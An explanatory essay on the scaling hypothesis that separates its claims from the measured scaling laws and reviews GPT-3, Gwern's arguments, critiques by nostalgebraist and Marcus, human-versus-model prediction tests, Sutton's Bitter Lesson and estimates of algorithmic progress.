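# The Scaling Hypothesis as an Informal Thesis about General Intelligence

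## What does the scaling hypothesis claim beyond the measured scaling laws?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making simple, general learning systems much larger is enough to produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual work that people do. It is an informal thesis. Its supporters have never agreed on one wording and have mostly presented it in essays, interviews and social media posts. The measurements behind it are more exact. Researchers have published formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a system's errors to its size and the amount of training. The thesis owes much of its authority to these formulas, but it claims far more than they establish.

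The scaling hypothesis is about neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A network's parameters are the numbers that determine those steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a network or to run it later.

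The scaling laws of 2020 describe only pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large collection of text. Loss is the average error of these predictions, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. It is measured in bits or nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The laws do not cover reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error with a reward for success.

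### Four claims under one name

People who argue about scaling often run four claims together. Short names help to keep them apart:

1. Predictability: loss falls along a smooth, known curve as compute, data and parameters grow.
2. Ability: lower loss brings broad new abilities.
3. Sufficiency: this continues all the way to general intelligence, with no missing ingredient.
4. Feasibility: the scale it takes is affordable, and the training data exist.

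The measured scaling laws cover only the hypothesis's claim of predictability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using transformers, the network design that most language models use. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters, for instance, cut the loss by 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size, which is a large part of why making models bigger began to look like a research plan.

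The curve has had exceptions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Smaller versions, up to 7.1 billion parameters, fell roughly on a straight line, but the full model missed that line noticeably on many, though not all, test datasets. Either Gopher had too little training or the trend bends at that size. The first explanation became more plausible in 2022, when DeepMind concluded from its work on a model called Chinchilla that training data should grow in proportion to model size, much faster than Kaplan's group had advised.

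Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would translate into better performance on language tasks, and they warned that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Within months, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and gave them each task as a text instruction, often followed by worked examples, with no further training. For most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4% with examples in the prompt, against a previous best of 68%. The same prompt format cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, a reversal that a loss curve would not show.

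GPT-3 also did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implies another. So by mid-2020 the evidence supported the ability claim as a tendency across many tasks, but not as a way to predict a particular skill from a model's loss.

The central claim of the scaling hypothesis is sufficiency, and the GPT-3 paper argues against one version of it. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits", because the training objective treats every token as equally important, useful assistants may need to pursue goals as well as predict, and a model that knows only text lacks experience of the physical world. They suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with RL, or adding images. Their co-authors included Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, so the criticism came from people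 sympathetic to scaling. If these additions are needed, then pretraining on text is not enough, but the broader claim that simple, general learning methods are enough could still be true, since RL and training on images are themselves general methods that can be scaled.

Feasibility depends partly on money and partly on the supply of text. Text looked plentiful until Chinchilla, because the 2020 advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model five times larger but only double the data. In The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, an interview from about spring 2022, Caballero, a student at the Montreal AI institute Mila, expected text and code to run short earlier than people had thought. Drawing in part on a conversation with Kaplan, he estimated that the most capable organization could obtain somewhere between 500 billion and 10 trillion tokens. The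 low end of that range is less than twice the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

### What the GPT-3 formula gives, and where it stops

The distance between predictability and the other claims shows up in a single calculation. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, the fitted curve was

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where the loss is in nats per token and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. That figure is easy to check: training costs roughly six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to 3.15 × 10^23, in line with the 3.14 × 10^23 that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists for the model.

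| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 nats | 18% |
| 3,640,000 (a thousand times more) | 1.24 nats | 29% |

The last column restates the loss as the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 28%, wherever one starts, because 1,000^(−0.048) is about 0.72. Each tenfold increase lowers it by roughly a tenth. The earlier curve from Kaplan and colleagues, (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, gives nearly the same two values, 1.76 and 1.25, although they had fitted it to models less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. That is an impressive prediction, but the formula only relates compute to loss, so the claim about ability has to rest on other evidence. A model that gives the correct token 29% instead of 18% might write sound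 proofs, or it might only have a better stock of facts and phrases.

Kaplan's group would not have endorsed the value of 1.24 as a forecast. Their formula has no floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Real text can't be predicted that well, because people could always have written something else. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used about a third of the estimate, and the thousandfold example exceeds the estimate by a factor of 364. They also conjectured that 1.7 nats might be close to the true unpredictability of natural language, in which case no model would reach 1.24.

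The formula has circulated mainly through Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), in which he wrote it out and made the thousandfold extrapolation. He also says that GPT-3 halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but he mistakenly compares about 3.3 bits for GPT-2 with 1.73 nats for GPT-3. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

Gwern also extrapolated the curve to human performance, which he called irresponsible. He guessed that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. By his figures, falling costs would reduce that to about $1 billion by 2038. The human benchmark is the weakest part of the estimate, because he had found no human score on the text in question. The feasibility claim still matters, because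 with an exponent as small as 0.048, modest changes in the target loss change the cost enormously.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Gwern distinguished the view that scale matters a great deal from the stronger view that it is sufficient. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. His analogy was the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. Even the strong hypothesis requires that someone first invent the right kind of network, but it holds that this had happened by 2020.

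According to the weak scaling hypothesis, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module. Each module will be very large and expensive, and compute is valuable mainly because it speeds up the search. Someone who holds this view can accept every published scaling law. They can also expect a rat-level system to reach human level mostly through growth, once all the modules exist.

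In 2020 Gwern, an outsider to both companies, thought OpenAI was betting like a startup that the strong hypothesis was true, with less money and fewer staff than DeepMind. He thought DeepMind held the weak hypothesis, which explained its interest in neuroscience and its habit of combining many specialized techniques in one system. His view of DeepMind soon became outdated, and by May 2022 he was listing it among the organizations that prioritized scaling.

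### Moravec and the connectionists

The idea long predates the measured scaling laws. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began estimating in the 1970s how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the rate its researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would have brain-matching hardware in the 2020s.

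Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, a piece of the nervous system that engineers could already imitate, and scaled up from there. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A computer vision program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second.

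Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, called an earlier forecast of Moravec's, from 1988, remarkably accurate on the price of computing, but that success concerns hardware. Moravec's number is the speed at which a finished mind runs, whereas the scaling laws concern the total computation used to train one. A machine running at his brain-equivalent speed would have needed about a century to train GPT-3, if one instruction counts as one operation. Moravec also did not think that speed was enough. In a published exchange with critics, Hanson and Moravec (1998), he said the requirement was trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, which robots would build up in stages as animals had. In *Rise of the Robots*, he therefore predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence only by 2050, decades after he expected the hardware to be available.

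Early neural network researchers, known as connectionists, supplied the networks to run on that hardware, but for a long time they could not show that the networks worked. Gwern reprints a recollection by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who was a graduate student at Berkeley when Geoffrey Hinton came to talk about neural networks, around 1981. The students built one, gave it a real problem, let it run overnight and then for another day, and gave up. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics chip could have done the same computation in less than a millisecond. The students' failure was therefore poor evidence against the approach, though more compute might not have rescued their network.

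### "Scale is all you need"

The slogan dates from the spring of 2022 or shortly before. In his interview with The Inside View, Caballero traced it to a shirt made by Jordi Armengol-Estapé, an intern at Mila, with the words "scale is all you need" and "AGI [artificial general intelligence] is coming". A colleague then began selling copies of the shirt to raise money for computing.

Many people connect the phrase instead with Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, though his best-known post doesn't use those exact words. On 14 May 2022, according to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was responding to Gato, a single DeepMind model that could caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. According to O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*, Gato's makers wanted to test whether one agent could become capable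 at many tasks and then learn more with little extra data. Gato could, and at 1.18 billion parameters it was small for its day. De Freitas drew a broader conclusion, about general intelligence itself.

De Freitas therefore asserts sufficiency in his post. He takes predictability and ability for granted and says almost nothing about cost or data supply. He also asks for better efficiency, "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA", so he did not mean size alone, as his sharpest critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, conceded. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus replied that errors of understanding which critics had described in 1988 were still there after billions of dollars of scaling, and that success on some problems does not guarantee success on the rest. As Marcus later put it, de Freitas denied that a paradigm shift was needed. That position is more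 defensible than the shirt's but harder to test, because "smarter memory" could turn out to be an engineering detail or a fundamental discovery.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded three days after de Freitas's post. He agreed that scaling is necessary but denied that it is sufficient. According to The Decoder's summary, he said machines would also have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and plan by breaking a complex task into parts, and nobody yet knew how to build machines that could do this. Within DeepMind, the researcher Murray Shanahan saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalization.

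## Why did Gwern expect scale to produce general intelligence?

Gwern had argued at length, in response to GPT-3, that scale would be sufficient, two years before De Freitas asserted it in a few lines. He began with an ability that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned, offered an explanation of why large networks acquire such abilities, and then argued that a model can't predict text well enough without understanding it.

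### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet it could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Gwern called this ability meta-learning, or learning to learn, and pointed to arithmetic, translation, anagrams and SAT word analogies. The ability impressed him because GPT-3 was otherwise crude. It used a design from 2018, could process only a short stretch of text at a time and was trained only on text. He had also expected the gains from size to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters. He thought that if a crude system had acquired this ability as a by-product, better and larger ones should acquire more.

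Examples improved GPT-3's accuracy a lot, but the reason was unclear. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with a longer list. The examples were other questions, so GPT-3 can't have learned the answers from them. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar and that the examples helped GPT-3 adjust.

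Translation is a clearer example. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) describes an experiment on French-to-English translation by another blogger, janus. Without examples, GPT-3 often repeated the French phrase or produced a blank line instead of translating. GPT-3 could already translate well, and the examples mainly indicated that translation was the task. Larger models were better at working out what a prompt asks for, which is a useful skill but weaker evidence of intelligence than the word "learning" suggests.

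### The blessings of scale

Gwern saw meta-learning as one case of a wider pattern he called the blessings of scale, in which problems of small neural networks disappear as model, data and compute grow. In one video game, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at the others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. After practice in millions of randomly varied simulations, a network controlling a robot hand learned to probe each new situation and adjust to it. Gwern lists many such successes but doesn't count the cases in which scaling disappointed, so readers can't tell from the list how reliable the pattern is.

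Gwern offered his explanation tentatively, because researchers still disagreed about why large networks generalize. He suggested that a large network contains a vast number of sub-models, each a possible way of fitting the data. Those that memorize examples or use surface features are learned fastest. If the network is small or the data is limited, training ends with the network relying on one of these.

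Addition is an example of how more data could change what a network learns. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorizing takes less space at first. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than that, and memorizing them would take more and more space, while the method stays the same size. Eventually the method predicts better in less space, and the network switches to it, perhaps suddenly. Gwern applied the same reasoning to meta-learning, arguing that when the data contain countless slightly different tasks, a general procedure for learning tasks works better than a separate routine for each.

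Something like this does happen in very small networks. Gwern's 2026 essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes networks that memorize a set of arithmetic problems, fail on new ones, and after much more training switch to a method that works on both. Researchers call this grokking. But Gwern also argues in the essay that ordinary training doesn't get today's large models past memorized facts and shortcuts to the underlying rules, so he now proposes training them differently. He has come to doubt that the process he described in 2020 finishes in the models he was writing about.

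### The pretraining thesis

The essay's most ambitious claim, which Gwern calls the pretraining thesis, is that good enough text prediction requires understanding. People's writing reflects logic, cause and effect, history and the behavior of physical objects, so a model that predicts it perfectly must have captured all of these. He describes the model's progress as a fall in loss, measured in bits per character. His loss figures are illustrative and come from his experience with small networks that predict one character at a time.

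| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| about 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, vocabulary and punctuation |
| just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
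| about 0.7 | As much as a person, by the human figure Gwern cites |

The early gains are large and easy, and the later ones are tiny. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. That is only about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, although any human reader would notice the mistake. A story that declares someone alive and, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

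By this stage the model makes few mistakes in spelling, grammar and common phrases. Gwern argued that most of its remaining errors occur where a person would have to think, such as in predicting whether ice cream in a freezer melts, which point an essay needs next, or what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests is planning. He compared this to life, where almost everyone handles everyday actions well but people differ in rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can lead to prison. A very small improvement in average loss could therefore reflect a large improvement in reasoning. He also asked how anyone could deny that a model understood if it predicted every text as well as a person could.

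Gwern had never found this convincing. He called the thesis "logically impeccable" but compared it to a magic trick, because theorists already knew of algorithms that would solve AI on a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might be another. There might not be enough text in the world for a model to learn from such faint signals. The networks might be far too small, or their design might prevent abstraction. Or a model might keep learning facts without ever learning to reason.

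Gwern had no new answer to these doubts, but the example of GPT-3 changed his mind. He also knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when its abilities would appear. His case therefore relies heavily on what GPT-3 gained over GPT-2 and how much the loss had to fall for that gain.

### How far the loss fell

Gwern mixed bits with nats when he claimed that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss. In matching units, the loss fell by about a quarter. Even the corrected figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-2's loss was measured on web pages and GPT-3's on a mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

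Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) compared the models more fairly in *The Pile* by running both on the same text from 22 sources. They measured loss in bits per byte, and a byte of English text is nearly always one character.

| Test text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 sources | 1.05 | 0.72 | 31% |
| General web pages | 0.94 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 0.92 | 0.62 | 32% |
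| Computer code | 1.65 | 0.56 | 66% |

The loss more than halved only on code and on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to leave almost nothing but English, so the large drop on the proceedings is unsurprising. For an older collection of news text, Brown and colleagues report a perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain) of 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3, a fall in loss of only 16%. The data from Gao and colleagues also confirm that Gwern's figure of 1.73 for GPT-3 is in nats, because 0.72 bits per byte is 1.70 nats per token.

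The correction slightly helps Gwern's argument. He had asked what cutting the loss by another 30% or so would bring, if halving it had brought so much. The loss on most English text had actually fallen by closer to a quarter or a third, so the next step he projected would be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

The absolute figures fit Gwern's argument less well. GPT-3 scored 0.72 bits per character overall and 0.62 on popular web pages, which is about the human level of 0.7, although Gwern thought models still trailed people by more than 0.4 bits. GPT-3 was also still near chance on some tests of whether one sentence implies another. The human figure may have been wrong. It rests on an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which a passage Gwern quotes puts anywhere from 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and Shannon's subjects were guessing at a different text. A proper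 test would compare people and models on the same passages.

### People against models at predicting text

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people, recruited from the staff and advisers of the AI safety group Redwood Research and from a Facebook group, guessed each token in random web pages before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

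A language model's training loss depends on the whole range of probabilities it assigns, not just on which token it considers most likely. So Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from the smallest GPT-2, and rated how likely each was. From these ratings they calculated a human perplexity, which was worse than that of the small GPT-2 models.

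This second result is less reliable. Participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to follow, and people are bad at giving exact probabilities even when they know a language well. In both experiments, participants were also handicapped by tokens, which often split words in odd places. When the researchers counted only whole words in the guessing game, the gap shrank considerably. They thought some people might beat a small GPT-2 with enough practice, but that even the best were very unlikely to beat much larger models.

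The study also undermines Gwern's guess that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person, which he used to estimate the compute needed to reach human level. One of the few figures he had found for human performance was a perplexity of 12 on a different collection of text. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected this figure, which earlier researchers had obtained by asking people how human various sentences looked, fitting a curve to the scores of weak models, and extending the curve far beyond them.

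They explained the result by saying that predicting text differs from writing it. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to assign probabilities to all of them, which depends on details such as the spelling of obscure names and each author's habits. Gwern's own arithmetic supports this. If understanding a pronoun lowers the loss by 0.014 bits per character, a model that gains a few hundredths of a bit by predicting names and phrasing better can have the lower loss even if it fails at many inferences that people find easy.

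In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern accepts that even GPT-2 appears to beat people at next-token prediction while doing far worse on benchmarks and in practical use, and that "something is clearly missing from the simple story we tell about it." He suspects that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter. Perfect prediction may still require understanding, but human-level loss can no longer be taken as the sign that a model understands, and nobody has proposed another loss value to replace it.

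### What loss says about ability

Loss could still be a useful guide to ability if each reduction brought a predictable gain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on attempts to predict large models' task scores from smaller models' losses in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Some earlier researchers had found that scores follow a straight line after a suitable mathematical transformation. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to such a line in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

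*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives more support to Gwern's view. Models with equal loss had similar abilities when the mixture of training data stayed the same, whether they reached that loss through more parameters, more data or a randomly chosen architecture. But the curve relating loss to performance differed greatly from task to task. Some curves were hard to predict, and on some tasks performance did not rise steadily as loss fell.

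The two findings are compatible. Among models trained on the same data, loss is a fair summary of overall ability and the design of the network matters little, as expected under the strong scaling hypothesis. But the loss curve does not show when a particular skill such as reasoning will appear, and the same loss can correspond to a different level of ability if the training data changes.

### Would larger models only be smoother?

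In his 2021 post, nost accepted much of the pretraining thesis. He agreed that loss would keep falling, perhaps until only the true unpredictability of text remained, and that a model that reached that point would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that models would become smarter fast enough to matter, because the abilities people associate with general intelligence might all depend on the last small reduction in loss, which no realistic amount of compute would achieve.

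Gwern would answer that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor. Given examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either prompting hid most of GPT-3's ability, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little. To find out which, he wanted researchers to train large models on the tasks themselves, so that the results no longer depended on whether a model interpreted its prompt correctly.

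After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost believed that scale mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He thought small models already had the strengths of large ones but said something absurd sooner. In one of his examples, GPT-3 summarized a Harry Potter film by having Dumbledore die and then turn up alive in a hospital, before the summary turned into a stranger's film review. He predicted that future models would be very useful but "banal". They would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and little would come of it.

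Early results already conflicted with part of this argument when he published it. He had written the draft in July 2021, and in November he added that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He had expected gradual improvement, but on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters. A reader later commented on the post that Google's PaLM, with about 500 billion parameters, seemed to jump on roughly a quarter of the tests.

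The prediction about abstract reasoning was wrong, since by 2026 language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. But those models had also been trained with extensive RL, so their success does not show whether larger pretraining runs alone would have been enough. His description of the errors has held up better, since Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* still lists simple, baffling mistakes among the things the scaling view fails to explain.

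### Gwern's forecasting record

Gwern was less accurate about companies than about technology. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'." He argued that rivals had the money and hardware but lacked the conviction. His prediction looked right at first. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one. But the prediction was wrong in the longer run, and an October 2025 note in the essay on his question of whether an arms race would follow reads "Roughly, yes."

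In May 2022 Gwern published a set of forecasts for the next two years, and he later added verdicts in brackets.

| Forecast in 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Fear of bad publicity will stop the largest companies from giving users direct access to their models | Wrong, and his most important mistake |
| Neural networks will displace older methods for data in tables | Largely true, though specialists in the older methods disagree |
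| Slightly altered images will no longer fool the largest vision models | Not yet proven; researchers dropped the question |
| Models will learn continually from new data without special techniques | Well supported by research, but not in use |
| A successor to DeepMind's Gato may or may not generalize remarkably | Unknown; DeepMind dropped the work after ChatGPT |

Gwern graded these forecasts himself, and the one about Gato could hardly have turned out wrong. The two that follow most directly from the blessings of scale, on altered images and continual learning, are also the ones not yet confirmed in practice. He blamed his biggest mistake on ChatGPT, which he says nobody could have predicted. Its popularity panicked the large companies into releasing their models.

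He had also expected at least one complete surprise and suggested it might come from mathematics, where he thought automated theorem proving was close to a sudden advance. When he graded that forecast, he decided the surprise had been ChatGPT.

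## Does the Bitter Lesson say that scale is all you need?

Gwern argued mainly from the behavior of one model. A year earlier, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, had drawn a similar-sounding conclusion from seventy years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Supporters of scaling often cite the essay alongside "scale is all you need", and Dario Amodei has called his own hypothesis basically the same as Sutton's. But Sutton was advising researchers on what kind of method to look for, and did not claim that they had already found it.

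### The argument from cheap computation

Sutton starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He wrote that most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available", and methods that can use it overtake methods that can't. Researchers could in principle both add human knowledge and use more computation, but Sutton thought that in practice time spent on one approach is lost to the other, people grow attached to their choice, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

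His first case is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with special hardware and a massive search through possible moves and replies. The researchers who had relied on human understanding were dismayed. They said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy or the way people played.

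Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and special features of the game, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched effectively at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had for Deep Blue. By playing against themselves, the programs learned a value function, an estimate of how well a position is likely to turn out, so they could judge a position without following every line to the end of the game. Self-play also turns computation into training data, so a program can keep improving without more human games.

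"The Bitter Lesson" gives speech recognition and computer vision only a paragraph each. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and simple shapes.

Sutton saw the same sequence in all four fields. Researchers first build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further progress. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because most researchers wanted the approach based on their own knowledge to win.

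### What Sutton left open

Sutton recommends search and learning because they seem to keep improving however much computation they are given. He never mentions language models, and he does not estimate when general intelligence will arrive or how much compute it would take. He also does not claim that scale is sufficient for general intelligence, which is the central claim of the scaling hypothesis.

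Sutton also leaves researchers plenty of methods to invent. He thinks the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects and other agents, are too complex to write by hand, so researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover them. Even the vision networks he praises have some structure built in, including convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation and not with human input.

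### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, objected to Sutton's account of chess because he considers Deep Blue a hybrid of search and human knowledge. Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second, but it scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of the game. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. According to Deep Blue's designers, that feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

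The best reply is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built two decades later. With no hand-made features, it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and reached a superhuman level in all three. A hybrid that wins for a while also fits Sutton's pattern, since he says that human knowledge always helps at first.

Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero supports Sutton, and his remaining objection is about timing. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. If so, a team that followed the lesson then would have chosen wrongly. He also points to factoring whole numbers, where human insight has brought far more progress than faster chips. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thought the lesson applied mostly where human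 knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. That limit seems right, and the lesson still clearly applies to language, because linguists never managed to write down all the rules.

### How much do ideas matter?

Some readers take a stronger message from Sutton, that clever ideas hardly matter next to computing power. Researchers can test this on language models by measuring how much compute an idea saves. A new design that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that such gains had contributed roughly half as much to progress as added compute. It estimated that models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

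In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this large gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They then compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, a leading type of language network before the transformer arrived in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 barely changed the rate at which its loss fell as compute increased.

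Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, most of it from two changes.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and model size | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

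The extrapolation is long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and they left out RL.

If the result is even roughly right, only a few ideas mattered, but they mattered enormously. This fits Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, which needs only one big invention (a scalable architecture), but it doesn't fit the view that any network would have worked.

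### Ideas that pay off mainly at large scale

The transformer's advantage grew with the compute behind it, which makes it hard to divide the credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a simple way to see why. Economists usually assume that

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling either one doubles capability. An extreme alternative is

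capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 instead takes capability to 100 × 100, or 10,000. The better algorithms were useless until the compute arrived, but without them the extra compute would have achieved much less. No single percentage describes how much of the gain came from compute.

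An idea of this kind is also easy to miss, because a test on a small model may show little benefit, and a laboratory with little compute gains little from adopting it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress in algorithms since 2012 might make training only 20 times more efficient for someone using 10^16 operations.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that researchers found ideas that work at large scale because they were scaling up and needed them. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have found different ideas, so the history doesn't prove that progress in algorithms stops when compute stops growing.

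### The record since 2022

Compute explains most of the recent progress in the best language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used regression to relate each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Between those periods, the best model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

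The figure of 5,000 is probably too high because it starts from one of Meta's Llama models, although OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in the same period. Nearly all the models were also transformers, so gains that the regression attributes to compute also depended on the transformer architecture. Ideas mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50 in about two years.

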